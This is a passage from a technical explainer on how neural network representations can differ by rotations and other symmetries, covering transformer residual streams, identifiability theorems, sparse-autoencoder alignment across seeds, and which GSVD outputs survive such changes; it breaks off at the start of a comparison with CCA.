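Transformers do allow rotations, in one part of the network. Each block of a transformer reads a vector called the residual stream, computes an update, and adds the update back to the stream. The stream itself never passes through a function like ReLU. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the algebra. Let x be the stream and F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x) the update, where σ is the nonlinearity. Choose any orthogonal matrix Q, then replace x with Qx, W_in with W_in Q^T, and W_out with Q W_out:

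1. The block now reads W_in Q^T Q x, which equals W_in x because Q^T Q = I. The nonlinearity therefore receives the same numbers as before.
2. The block writes Q W_out σ(W_in x), which is QF(x).
3. The new stream is Qx + QF(x) = Q(x + F(x)), so the next block also receives a rotated stream and can undo the rotation in the same way.

The rotation must start with the vectors that encode the input words and end at the layer that produces the output. *ARO* (2026) stresses that all the layers in between must share the same matrix.

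The other condition concerns normalisation. Many language models use RMSNorm, which divides the stream by its root mean square before each block. A rotation preserves length, so rotating the stream before or after this division gives the same result, a fact used in *QuaRot* (2024). But RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, and a general rotation would mix coordinates with different gains. Moving the gains into the weight matrices that follow avoids this problem and leaves the function unchanged. If the gains stay where they are and differ from one another, only signed permutations of the coordinates still preserve the function, as Sweeney (2026) proves in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*.

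LayerNorm, an older alternative to RMSNorm, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. This singles out the direction whose entries are all equal, so Sweeney's result for LayerNorm allows only permutations and a single sign flip of the whole stream. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) restores the rotations by rewriting LayerNorm as RMSNorm and moving the subtraction into neighbouring linear layers.

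Sweeney tested the permitted changes on seven transformers, and no output score changed by more than about 0.0001. Flipping the signs of individual coordinates is not a permitted change in GPT-2, because GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, and doing so changed the outputs by up to about 106.

A symmetry is a change to the representation that would leave the outputs the same, but training doesn't necessarily make every such change. Sweeney found that models fine-tuned from the same base kept 96.2% to 100% of their coordinates in the inherited positions. For separately pretrained models, such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, no signed permutation of the whole stream predicted held-out activations well, and only 0.5% to 3.1% of coordinates had matches that stayed the same across different sets of prompts. These results are a good reason to reserve the shared-units arrangement for models with the same base.

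### What identical probabilities imply

The second source of freedom would disappear if the data determined the right probabilities for every input, because any two perfect solutions would then compute the same function. Roeder and colleagues proved what follows for the last hidden layer. Their theorem covers models that calculate the probability of a label y for an input x as

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′)),

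where the sum runs over all possible labels y′. Here f(x) is the last hidden representation, with M coordinates, and g(y) is a vector of the same length for each label. Most classifiers have this form, and so do language models such as GPT-2, whose "labels" are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words).

Suppose two such models, (f, g) and (f′, g′), give exactly the same probabilities. The proof is short:

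1. Take two labels, a and b. The models agree on p(a | x) / p(b | x), and dividing one probability by the other cancels the sums in the denominators.
2. Taking logarithms leaves (g(a) − g(b)) · f(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b)) · f′(x).
3. Repeat this for M pairs of labels and collect the differences as the columns of two square matrices, L and L′. Then L^T f(x) = L′^T f′(x) for every x.
4. If both matrices are invertible, f(x) = A f′(x), where A = (L^T)⁻¹ L′^T is the same matrix for every input.

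The last representation is identifiable up to an invertible linear map. A stronger result would need further assumptions, because multiplying the representation f by any invertible matrix A and the label vectors g by (A^T)⁻¹ leaves all their dot products unchanged. One model can therefore represent a pattern ten times as strongly as the other if its label vectors are a tenth as large in the corresponding direction.

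Step 4 depends on the paper's diversity condition, which says that the label vectors must differ in enough directions. This requires at least M + 1 labels, where M is the number of units in the last layer. GPT-2 can meet the condition because it has about 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand units in its last layer. A classifier with ten classes can meet it only if its last layer has nine units or fewer, which rules out most ten-class image classifiers.

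The theorem also assumes exact equality, which in practice would require unlimited data and perfect training. Roeder and colleagues tested how close the representations of real models come to being related by an invertible linear map. They used the mean canonical correlation, which equals 1 when such a map relates them exactly. In small image models, this correlation rose with the amount of data and with model width. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The last hidden layers were more strongly correlated than three earlier layers, as one would expect, since the theorem does not cover earlier layers.

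Nelson and colleagues have since extended the theory to these layers. They show that if the network's outputs are identifiable, an intermediate layer is nearly identifiable up to rotations, reflections and shifts. If 1 + L bounds how much the layers above it stretch or shrink small distances, the permitted error is proportional to √(2L + L²), which is zero when those layers preserve distances exactly. This rules out the ReLU rescaling from the earlier example, because a layer that multiplies one direction by 0.5 and another by 4 doesn't preserve distances. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is hard to test on real networks, so the theorem gives a reason to expect rotations but can't be used to predict the size of the error for a particular pair of networks.

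### What nearly identical probabilities imply

The theorem assumes that two networks' probabilities agree exactly, which never happens in real networks. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can have almost identical probabilities and still have last-layer representations that are far from any linear relation. They measured the difference in probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p/p′) when the labels follow p. It is closely related to the usual training loss and is zero when the distributions are identical.

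In the construction's first model, the label vectors point in different directions from a common centre, and the inputs for each label cluster around its vector. The second model has the same arrangement with the labels permuted. As all the label vectors are made longer, both models assign more probability to the correct label, so their probabilities converge, but the clusters stay where they are. In a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001.

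The proof by Roeder and colleagues fails here because it uses the probabilities of all the labels, including very unlikely ones. Suppose one model gives a cat photograph a one-in-a-million chance of being a lorry, and another gives it one in a billion. The difference adds only about 0.000007 to the KL divergence, but the logarithms in step 2 differ by 6.9. Training therefore does little to reduce such differences, although they help determine the position of lorries relative to cats in the representation.

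Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in real classifiers. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a last layer of only two units so that they could plot it. The truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships in one network, and between automobiles and horses in another. The test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation was only 0.55.

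This experiment shows that equally good networks can arrange their classes differently, but it is weaker evidence for the theorem than it may seem, because the two networks were not close to computing the same function. The KL divergence between them was about 1.13, so their probabilities typically differed by a factor of about three. Two units are also unusually few for ten classes, and force each cluster to have only two neighbours.

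They then proposed a distance that gives unlikely labels as much weight as likely ones. Its main ingredient, for each label y, is

SD[ log p(y | x) / ψ(y) − log p′(y | x) / ψ′(y) ],

where SD is the standard deviation over inputs. The scaling factor ψ(y) is the standard deviation of log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) for a fixed reference label y₀, and ψ′(y) is the same quantity for the second model. The full distance takes the largest such value over the labels, repeats the calculation with inputs and labels exchanging roles, and adds two minor terms. If the result is at most ε, then a matching measure of dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2Mε.

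This guarantee is hard to use because it is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two units and about 0.001 for 512. The CIFAR-10 pair had a distance of about 1.55, well above this limit. The distance may still be a useful guide outside that range. Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 networks at each of several widths on a simple artificial task. Wider networks tended to have smaller distances between them and more similar representations.

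### When does training fix the geometry?

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studied linear networks, which compute y = W₂W₁x and are simple enough to analyse completely. Suppose the task is y = 6x and the network has one hidden unit. Any two weights whose product is 6 solve the task, such as 1 and 6, or 100 and 0.06. The hidden activation can therefore be x, 100x or any other non-zero multiple of x. If we also require the smallest sum of squared weights, both weights must be √6 or both must be −√6. The hidden activation is then about 2.45x or −2.45x, so only its sign is undetermined.

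The same thing happens with more units. Replacing W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the function unchanged for any invertible Q. Choosing the smallest weights leaves only the orthogonal ones. Braun and colleagues describe four kinds of solution, writing H for the matrix of hidden activations:

| kind of solution | what it minimises, besides training error | hidden representation |
|---|---|---|
| general | nothing | almost arbitrary |
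| least-squares | the size of the overall map, ‖W₂W₁‖² | almost arbitrary |
| minimum representation norm | ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖² | determined up to rotation and reflection |
| minimum weight norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | determined up to rotation and reflection |

In the first two cases, even the row space can vary, because the hidden layer may carry parts of the input that the task doesn't need, as long as W₂ cancels them. For example, Braun and colleagues found a solution to a task about a hierarchy of objects where the hidden representations of the objects formed the outline of an elephant. In the last two cases, the Gram matrix depends only on the training data. But the two rules generally give different Gram matrices, so two networks that follow different rules can differ in which inputs they represent as similar, even if they compute the same function.

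Good performance doesn't force a network into the constrained groups. Braun and colleagues show that a network can have low error on new data, or be robust to noise in its inputs, and still have an arbitrary representation. Robustness to noise in the weights does rule out arbitrary representations. Noise in W₂ does more damage when the hidden activations are large, and noise in W₁ does more damage when W₂ is large, so the networks most robust to weight noise are the solutions with minimum representation norm, which keep both small.

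Nonlinear networks have comparable freedom in their representations. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then altered it until the hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image. Theiss and colleagues found conditions under which choosing the solution with the smallest norm makes the geometry unique in networks with one nonlinear hidden layer. Each feature's weight in that geometry reflects how much the feature contributes to the function.

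These results describe which solutions exist, but ordinary training may reach some of them more often than others. Weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights, pushes networks towards the solutions in the fourth row of the table, and starting from small weights seems to have a similar effect. Two networks trained in the same way therefore plausibly differ mainly by a rotation, but the linear theory doesn't prove this for the networks people use in practice.

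### Different seeds and a rotation

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested this idea on transformers using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and researchers often treat these directions as features. The encoder computes how strongly each direction is present, and the decoder stores the directions.

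The main test used nine copies of Pythia-70m, a language model with 71 million parameters and a residual stream of 512 coordinates, trained from different seeds. McCann trained an SAE on one copy and applied it to the activations of the others. The score was explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction, 0 for always predicting the mean, and negative for anything worse. McCann then used Procrustes alignment to find the rotation that brought the second network's activations closest to the first's, and applied the same SAE again. The ranges below cover different places in the network:

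| | before rotation | after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| explained variance | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| mean correlation between a feature's activity in the two networks | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| features with a correlation above 0.5 | 0% to 8% | 15% to 51% |

The same pattern appeared in five much smaller transformers, each with about 104,000 parameters and trained to check brackets. Explained variance rose from between −1.53 and −0.58 to between 0.965 and 0.987.

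The first row of the table is poor evidence that the features match, though it is the most striking. McCann gave an SAE from the bracket task random Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and it explained 94% to 98% of the variance in most places. An SAE can evidently reconstruct noise well if the noise varies in the right directions, so a rotation that only lined up the directions of greatest variance could also restore the score. The correlations are a better test because they measure whether a feature is active on the same inputs in both networks. They improve a great deal, but in most places either fewer than half of the features reach 0.5 or the average stays well below 0.5. McCann accepts that a non-orthogonal difference remains.

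The paper makes the stronger claim that the rotation is random, as if drawn uniformly from all possible rotations. The distance between the fitted matrix R and the identity averaged 31.99, compared with about 32.00 for a random rotation of this size, and the eigenvalues of R were spread as a random rotation's would be. Both tests depend only on the eigenvalues, so a matrix that moves every coordinate one place along, and the last to the front, would also pass. McCann separately ruled out permutations, but R could still be another kind of structured rotation. Procrustes alignment also constrains R only weakly in directions where the activations barely vary, so part of R may look random for that reason. In the accompanying LessWrong post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann asks readers to scrutinise this claim most closely.

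Another result is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. McCann trained a separate SAE on each network and, without applying any rotation, found that at least 99% of the features in the intermediate layers had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.5. The average best cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. If the networks' directions differed by a random rotation, the best match among about 4,000 unrelated directions in 512 dimensions would typically have a cosine below 0.2. McCann explains this by saying that the decoders line up while the encoders read from a rotated frame, but a decoder also has to reconstruct the rotated activations, so its directions should have rotated too.

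SAEs trained on two different models may match almost completely because they started from the same random directions and kept much of them. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs trained on a single model from different seeds can share as little as 30% of their features, so such a match between different models is suspicious. The correlations in the table avoid this problem because they come from one SAE applied to both networks.

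McCann also compared an early checkpoint of one Pythia-70m run with its final state. The SAE again failed without a rotation, with an explained variance of −0.86, but reached 0.73 with one. This result comes from one pair of checkpoints at one layer, but it suggests that coordinates can change a lot early in training, whereas Sweeney found them stable during fine-tuning. The largest model in the experiments has 71 million parameters. McCann says that a pair of large open models for which rotation brought no improvement would refute the hypothesis.

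Nelson and colleagues measured the same kind of agreement without SAEs, by fitting different transformations between two runs of Pythia-160M. Their error is the average distance remaining after the fit, as a fraction of the representation's diameter. The best permutation left an error of 0.219, a rotation with overall rescaling left 0.150, and a general linear map left 0.131. For two ResNet-18 image classifiers, the errors were 0.382, 0.206 and 0.175. In both pairs, allowing rotation and rescaling reduced the error substantially, and allowing general linear maps reduced it only a little further, which fits the idea that training fixes most of the geometry. But for the Pythia pair, even the best linear map left more than half of the permutation's error, so a substantial part of the difference between these networks isn't a change of coordinates.

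## Which GSVD outputs survive that indeterminacy?

Whether a GSVD result survives a change to a network's units depends on whether the change acts on the rows or the columns of the network's matrix. Units are rows in the shared-inputs arrangement and columns in the shared-units arrangement, so a rotation that is harmless in one can invalidate the result in the other.

Both cases follow from one property of the decomposition. Multiply A and B on the left by orthogonal matrices Q and R, and on the right by the same invertible matrix H. Then

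QAH = (QU) C (H^T X)^T and RBH = (RV) S (H^T X)^T.

QU and RV are still orthogonal and H^T X still has full column rank, so this is a GSVD of the new pair with the same C and S. Edelman and Wang use the same property to define the strengths as the diagonal matrices we can reach from A and B by such changes. We can therefore rotate the rows of the two matrices independently, and apply any invertible map to the columns of both, without changing the strengths, provided the map is the same for both.

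### Networks that share inputs

With shared inputs, any change to the units acts on the left. Rotating each network's units changes only the recipes in U and V, even if the two rotations are unrelated and the layers have different widths. Reordering units and flipping their signs are special cases. The rotations don't affect joint truncation either, because the leading directions of the stack depend only on A^T A + B^T B, which stays the same.

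Multiplying A by a positive number t multiplies every ratio by t but leaves the directions of the patterns and their order unchanged. Dividing each matrix by the square root of the sum of its squared entries makes the ratios independent of t.

ReLU layers also allow individual units to be rescaled, which is neither a rotation nor an overall rescaling. In the previous section's example, two networks gave identical outputs although the second network's cat unit was four times as strong. Their GSVD gives c² = 0.5 for the car pattern and c² = 1/17, or about 0.06, for the cat pattern. We would conclude that the cat pattern belongs almost entirely to the second network.

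A simple fix is to multiply each unit's activations by the size of its outgoing weights before the GSVD. The cat unit's outgoing weight is 2 in the first network and 0.5 in the second, so its row becomes (2, 0, 2, 0) in both. The car unit's outgoing weight is 4 in both, so its row becomes (0, 4, 4, 0), and both components have c² = 0.5 again. This works for unit-by-unit rescaling but not for general linear maps, which mix the units.

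Suppose we replace A by MA and B by NB, where M and N are any invertible matrices. The row spaces don't change, so their intersection and the numbers of common and distinct components also stay the same.

The ratios have no such protection. Choose M = U D U^T, where D is diagonal with positive entries d_i. Then

MA = U D U^T U C X^T = U (DC) X^T.

The patterns and recipes stay the same, but the ratio of component i becomes d_i c_i/s_i. (Strictly, we also have to rescale the columns of X so that the squared strengths add up to 1 again.) Since we can choose each d_i freely, we can give the common components any positive ratios. This matters for the last hidden layer of a classifier or language model, because Roeder and colleagues proved that even identical probabilities determine that layer's representation only up to an invertible linear map. In that case every component is common, but the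 ratios could be anything.

### The distinct part can move too

The patterns that only A has are not as stable as the patterns that both networks have. For example, let B have the single row (1, 0) and let A have rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). The common pattern is (1, 0) and A's distinct pattern is (0, 1). Replacing A's first row with (1, 1) is an invertible change, because subtracting the second row undoes it.

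The common pattern must still be (1, 0), because it spans B's row space. A's distinct pattern is A^T A w, where w = (0, 1) is a weighting of the inputs that B sends to zero. Since Aw = (1, 1), A^T A w is the sum of A's two rows, (1, 1) + (0, 1) = (1, 2). A's distinct pattern has turned by about 27 degrees, although neither row space has changed. The common component's c² has also dropped from 1/2 to 1/3.

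If A's rows are independent, an invertible map can turn A's distinct subspace into any subspace of A's row space that has the right dimension and meets the common subspace only at zero. In the example, that means any direction except (1, 0). To show this, we choose a basis of the common subspace and extend it in any way to a basis of A's row space. Some invertible M turns A's rows into this new basis. We do the same for B, using the same basis of the common subspace. The new rows are then the GSVD patterns, up to length, so the patterns we added for A are its distinct ones.

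Two related objects survive. One is the set of input weightings that B sends to zero. In the example, w = (0, 1) before and after the change. The other is the part of A's row space perpendicular to the common subspace, which is also (0, 1) both times. To describe what only one network has, without assuming that training fixes the geometry, a researcher should report that perpendicular part instead of the GSVD's own distinct patterns.

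Another option is to remove the freedom beforehand by whitening each layer, which means replacing A by (AA^T)^(−1/2) A so that its rows are perpendicular and have length 1. Williams, Kunz and colleagues include this step in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* when they want a distance that ignores invertible linear maps. Any such map applied before whitening becomes a rotation afterwards. But whitening also turns A^T A and B^T B into projections onto the two row spaces, so every common component has c² = 0.5 exactly and each distinct subspace is perpendicular to the common one. The GSVD then gives only the row spaces and their intersection, with no graded information. In noisy data the intersection usually contains only the zero vector, which leaves just the row spaces.

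Joint truncation avoids the empty intersection, but its result depends on scale, so invertible maps can change it. In the earlier example with the 10-degree tilt, the stack's singular values were 2.231, 1, 1 and 0.156, and keeping three directions gave one common component. Scaling B's second unit, which responds only to input 3, to a tenth of its size changes the singular values to 2.231, 1, 0.156 and 0.1. Keeping three directions now preserves the tilt and discards B's second unit, and the common component disappears. An analyst who noticed the drop after the second value would keep two directions, which restores the common component but still loses the component that only B has. In a ReLU layer, multiplying the unit's outgoing weights by ten would compensate for the scaling and leave the network's outputs unchanged.

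### Networks that share units

When the networks share units, applying the same invertible map M to the units of both multiplies their matrices on the right and leaves the strengths unchanged. The patterns, which are now directions over the units, change from x to M^T x, so each is the same component in new coordinates. When the networks share inputs instead, applying the same map to both can change the strengths. For example, if unit 1 is active only in the first network and unit 2 only in the second, doubling unit 1 in both networks increases only the first network's activity.

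Rotating the two networks' representations separately can change the c² values. Suppose a layer has two units, with covariance matrix diag(4, 1) in one network and diag(1, 4) in the other. The second representation could be the first rotated by 90 degrees, or the first with its two units swapped. If the axes matched, both components would have c² = 0.5. Instead, the ratios of variances are 4 and 1/4, so c² is 0.8 for one component and 0.2 for the other, and the GSVD indicates a difference where there may be none.

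Smaller rotations can change c² nearly as much when a few directions dominate the variance. If the variances are 100 and 1 instead of 4 and 1, rotating one network by only 10 degrees gives c² values of about 0.83 and 0.17. The rotation adds about 100 × sin²(10°), or 3, to the variance along a direction where it was only 1.

The table collects the results. "Moves with the units" means that the output is the same once we allow for the new coordinates.

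| output | shared inputs, separate rotations | shared inputs, one network rescaled by t | shared inputs, separate invertible maps | shared units, one invertible map for both | shared units, separate rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| numbers of common and distinct components | same | same | same | same | can change |
| ratios c/s | same | multiplied by t | any positive values for common components | same | can change |
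| directions of individual patterns | same | same | can change | move with the units | can change |
| common subspace | same | same | same | moves with the units | can change |
| distinct subspaces | same | same | can change | move with the units | can change |

Rescaling one network has the same effect in both arrangements. The counts in the last column can change only if at least one network leaves some directions of unit space unused. Otherwise, every component is common before and after the rotation. As before, tied ratios leave the individual patterns undetermined even if neither network changes.

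The common subspace in the table is the exact intersection of the row spaces. It differs from the balanced subspace, which contains the patterns with c² near 0.5. The balanced subspace depends on the ratios, so for networks that share inputs, it survives separate rotations of their representations but not separate invertible maps. Researchers would usually report the balanced subspace for noisy data, and their conclusions would then rest on the assumption that training fixes a representation up to a rotation and an overall scale. The evidence in the previous section makes it plausible that this assumption holds for networks trained in the same way, but only approximately.

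### Aligning the units first

If the units of separately trained networks don't correspond, it seems reasonable to match them first and then run the GSVD with shared units. This requires deciding which matches to allow. Williams and colleagues make this decision explicit by choosing a set of allowed transformations and treating two representations as equivalent if one of those transformations turns the first into the second. Allowing only permutations is the strictest choice, because every unit needs its own counterpart. Allowing rotations is looser, and allowing invertible linear maps is looser still.

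With units as rows again, Procrustes alignment finds the orthogonal matrix Q that minimises the distance between A and QB. If AB^T has the SVD L Σ K^T, the solution is Q = L K^T. Entry (i, k) of AB^T is the product of unit i's activation in the first network and unit k's in the second, summed over all inputs, so column j of both matrices must come from the same input. But if we have paired inputs, we can use the shared-inputs arrangement, which is unaffected by rotations anyway.

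Alignment is still useful when only some of the inputs are paired. We could fit the rotation on ordinary text that both models read, then apply it to unpaired activations. The patterns would also be directions in one model's activation space, so a researcher could look for them in new inputs.

Without paired inputs, we might match the two networks' principal axes in order of variance, starting with the largest. This makes the covariances diag(4, 1) and diag(1, 4) identical, which is right if one network is a rotated copy of the other. But it would also make the covariances identical for two unrelated networks that both had variances 4 and 1. The ratios would compare only the sorted variances, with no evidence that the matched directions respond to the same things.

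A free linear alignment goes further and can erase every difference. Let Σ_A and Σ_B be two full-rank covariance matrices of the same size, and set T = Σ_A^(1/2) Σ_B^(−1/2). Then

T Σ_B T^T = Σ_A^(1/2) Σ_B^(−1/2) Σ_B Σ_B^(−1/2) Σ_A^(1/2) = Σ_A.

After this alignment, every component has c² = 0.5, whatever the networks have learned. For diag(4, 1) and diag(1, 4), T is diag(2, 0.5), which doubles one unit and halves the other.

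Fitting the linear map by regression on paired inputs is less drastic, but it makes the comparison one-sided. Suppose we replace the second network's activations with their best linear prediction of the first network's. If the prediction explains a fraction r of the variance along some component, the variance ratio is 1/r and c² = 1/(1 + r). A perfect prediction gives 0.5, and one that explains a quarter of the variance gives 0.8. No component can have c² below 0.5, so none will look specific to the second network, because the regression discards whatever in that network doesn't help to predict the first. Swapping the networks would give a different answer. Williams and colleagues point out the same asymmetry in similarity scores based on regression.

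Flexible alignments can also overfit. A rotation of 512 units has 130,816 free parameters, and a general linear map has 262,144. Williams and colleagues found that distances allowing more flexible alignments needed more inputs to stabilise. When they allowed rotations that mixed all the positions and channels of a convolutional layer, the distance was still rising at 10,000 images, the whole CIFAR-10 test set. An alignment fitted on too few inputs therefore makes networks look more alike than they are. It is safer to fit the alignment on one set of inputs and run the GSVD on another.

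More activation data won't settle which alignment is right, though. Suppose one model's activations have covariance diag(4, 1), and a second model's are the same except that unit 2's are twice as large, giving diag(4, 4). A permutation or rotation leaves the units where they are and gives c² of 0.5 and 0.2. A free linear alignment halves unit 2 and gives 0.5 for both. The right choice depends on the next layer's weights, which can't be inferred from the activations. If the weights on unit 2 are half as large in the second model, nothing downstream has changed and 0.5 is the better answer. If they are the same in both models, the second model relies more on unit 2 and the difference is real.

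A reasonable rule is to allow only transformations of the compared layer that would leave the network's outputs unchanged. For the residual stream of an RMSNorm transformer with its gains left in place, these are reordering coordinates and flipping their signs. For a hidden ReLU layer, they are reordering units and rescaling each one separately. An alignment that allows other transformations may hide differences that affect the network's outputs.

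### Models with a common ancestor

A model and its fine-tuned version need no alignment if unit i still plays the role it had before fine-tuning. The best cases for shared units are such a pair and two late checkpoints of one training run. Training changes weights in small steps, and usually nothing makes two units swap roles along the way. Sweeney found that fine-tuned models kept nearly all their coordinates in the inherited positions, which is consistent with this.

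Another reason is that if fine-tuning barely changes the later layers, they still depend on the same directions in the earlier layer's activations. Rotating those activations would then change the outputs, because nothing downstream would undo the rotation. Separately trained networks lack this constraint because each network's later layers have adapted to its own coordinates.

In an idealised setting, we can show that fine-tuning doesn't use the freedom to change weights without changing the function. Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, analyse models that start from the same pretrained weights θ₀ and change so little that the output is approximately linear in the change:

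f(x) = f₀(x) + φ(x) · (θ − θ₀),

where φ(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Their result implies that two such models can't compute the same function with different weights. The argument takes three steps:

1. The gradient of any loss on the outputs is a weighted sum of the vectors φ(x) for the training inputs. Gradient training without weight decay therefore keeps θ − θ₀ in the span of these vectors.
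2. If two fine-tuned models give the same output on every input, the difference between their weights is perpendicular to every φ(x).
3. That difference is also in the span of the φ(x), by step 1, and the only vector that is both in the span and perpendicular to it is zero.

If the weights are equal, the activations are too, so unit i must mean the same in both models. The argument relies on the linear approximation being accurate, which it may not be for long or aggressive fine-tuning. Step 1 also fails under weight decay, unless the weights decay towards θ₀ instead of zero.

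The LessWrong post *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM* gives a more informal and speculative argument for the same conclusion. Heavy pretraining may make one set of features stand out as the most useful for a new task, so different fine-tuning runs would tend to use it and end up in the same loss basin, a region of weight space with low loss throughout. One practical test is to average the two models' weights and measure the loss. If units had changed places, averaging would mix weights that do different jobs, and the loss would probably rise. A low loss is therefore decent evidence that positions still correspond.

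Not all fine-tuning passes this test. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues trained one model on the same data with six losses. Supervised fine-tuning and two variants that filter or reweight the examples changed the weights in almost the same way, with cosines of at least 0.97. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, added a component in a new direction but stayed in the same basin. DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, moved the weights in an orthogonal subspace and ended up behind a barrier of higher loss. It also scored highest on the GSM8K mathematics problems, with 93.5% compared with 87–88%.

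The CKA similarity of the representations also collapsed for DPO. Rotating the units leaves CKA unchanged, so the activations must have changed by more than a rotation. A shared-units GSVD of the original model and the DPO version would probably show many one-sided components. Some would be real changes and others could come from units that no longer correspond, and we couldn't tell them apart by their strengths.

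The correspondence can also fail for more mundane reasons:

- An early checkpoint may be too far from the final model. In McCann's comparison of two checkpoints from one run, a dictionary trained on one of them failed on the other until a rotation lined them up.
- Somebody may have transformed the weights after training. QuaRot, for example, rotates a model's residual stream to make the model easier to compress. The outputs are designed to stay the same, but coordinate i no longer means what it did.
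- Pruning can delete units and shift the positions of the rest.
- The two models may have read different inputs. Then the covariances differ even if the models are identical, and the GSVD will report a change in the data as a change in the model.

An easy control for the last problem is to run the original model on both sets of inputs and measure how far c² is from 0.5. For the other problems, we can give both models the same inputs and compute the GSVD in both arrangements. If one model is a rotated copy of the other, every component will be balanced with shared inputs but not with shared units. A more direct check is to fit a Procrustes rotation, which should be close to the identity, at least in the directions where the activations vary enough to determine it.

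### Do all networks share a weight subspace?

Matching by position can also make it unclear how universal a result is. The main claim of Kaushik and colleagues is that many networks with the same architecture converge, layer by layer, to a shared low-dimensional subspace of weights, "regardless of initialization, task, or domain". They analysed more than 1,200 models. For each layer, they stacked the weights of many models, subtracted the mean, and used an SVD to find the leading directions. For 500 adapters (small sets of added weights) that others had trained for the language model Mistral-7B, 16 or fewer directions accounted for most of the variance. They also used 16 directions to rebuild five vision transformers that had played no part in finding the subspace. The rebuilt models had an average accuracy of 87.8%, compared with 91.3% for the originals.

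Stacking weights by position is the shared-units arrangement with weights in place of activations. Critics have objected that many of these models descend from the same pretrained base, which would make a common subspace much less surprising. The Mistral adapters certainly share a base. Kaushik and colleagues describe their 500 vision transformers as having varied initialisations, but they took the models unfiltered from a public repository, and critics suspect that most are fine-tunes too.

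The method also couldn't detect a shared subspace in separately trained transformers if their units were in different orders. Suppose the rows of a weight matrix vary mainly along a few directions, and the network is copied 500 times, each time with the previous layer's units in a different random order. All 500 copies compute the same function. But the covariance of the rows, pooled over the copies, approaches aI + bJ, where I is the identity, J is a matrix of ones, and a and b are numbers. No direction stands out except the one whose entries are all equal. Networks that differ only in the order of their units would therefore appear to share almost nothing.

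Their theory has the same difficulty. The link they prove between weights and functions assumes shared pretrained weights, and they present it as motivation, not as a proof of universality. A separate theorem covers independently trained networks, but it assumes, among other things, that when two networks have similar weight subspaces in one layer, the inputs to their next layers have similar covariances. Two networks that differ only in the order of their first-layer units can violate this assumption. Their first-layer subspaces are identical, since the order of the rows doesn't affect a row space, but the next layer might receive inputs with covariance diag(4, 1) in one network and diag(1, 4) in the other. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption need not hold for every architecture.

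The experiment on nine ResNet-50 image classifiers is better evidence, because all nine were trained from scratch. It avoids the ordering problem by comparing only spatial kernels, the small grids of weights that a convolution slides across an image. A 3 × 3 kernel becomes a list of nine numbers, and each position in the list means the same thing in every network, so reordering the units only reorders the lists. Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt each of five networks from directions found in the other eight. Average accuracy was 77.9% when they kept 80% of the variance and 80.85% when they kept 95%, compared with 81% for the original networks. Directions computed without the target network worked almost as well as directions computed with it, so the kernels vary in similar ways across networks.

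But we can learn little from a subspace of a nine-dimensional space about which units the networks have or how they connect. Most convolutions in a standard ResNet-50 are 1 × 1, so each kernel is a single number. If the analysis treats them the same way, one direction reproduces them exactly, whatever the network has learned.

Kaushik and colleagues point out a further ambiguity for the adapters, which closely matches the invertible maps in the table. An adapter stores its change to a weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices, FG, and for any invertible R the pair FR and R⁻¹G gives the same product. They note that their analysis therefore describes the stored matrices, and that working with the product would avoid the ambiguity. The span of the stored vectors is still a property of the adapter itself, because replacing G by R⁻¹G does not change its row space. The share of variance along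 each direction can change, because R can stretch some directions and shrink others.

The experiment that comes closest to testing the universal claim used 20 small generative models of three-dimensional shapes, all trained from scratch and built from ordinary weight matrices. Kaushik and colleagues kept enough directions to explain 95% of the variance. The rebuilt models still produced recognisable shapes, although their average distance from the true shape rose from 0.051 to 0.087. However, a 95% threshold doesn't limit the number of directions, so if all 20 models were used to define the subspace, they could be reconstructed well even if they had nothing in common. A stronger test would first match the units of separately trained networks, using only permutations and other changes that preserve the outputs, and then count how many directions are needed to reconstruct a new network.

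## What does the GSVD show that CCA, CKA and related methods do not?

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and the GSVD both return a list of patterns with a number for each, but the numbers mean different things. CCA measures how closely the patterns of two networks agree, regardless of their strength. The exact GSVD measures how strong a pattern is in one network relative to the other, but counts it as common only if both networks contain exactly the same pattern.

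### Angles between patterns

Suppose two networks with two units each see the same four inputs, and every unit's activations average to zero:

| | input 1 | input 2 | input 3 | input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, unit 1 | 3 | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| A, unit 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| B, unit 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| B, unit 2 | 1.4 | −1.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

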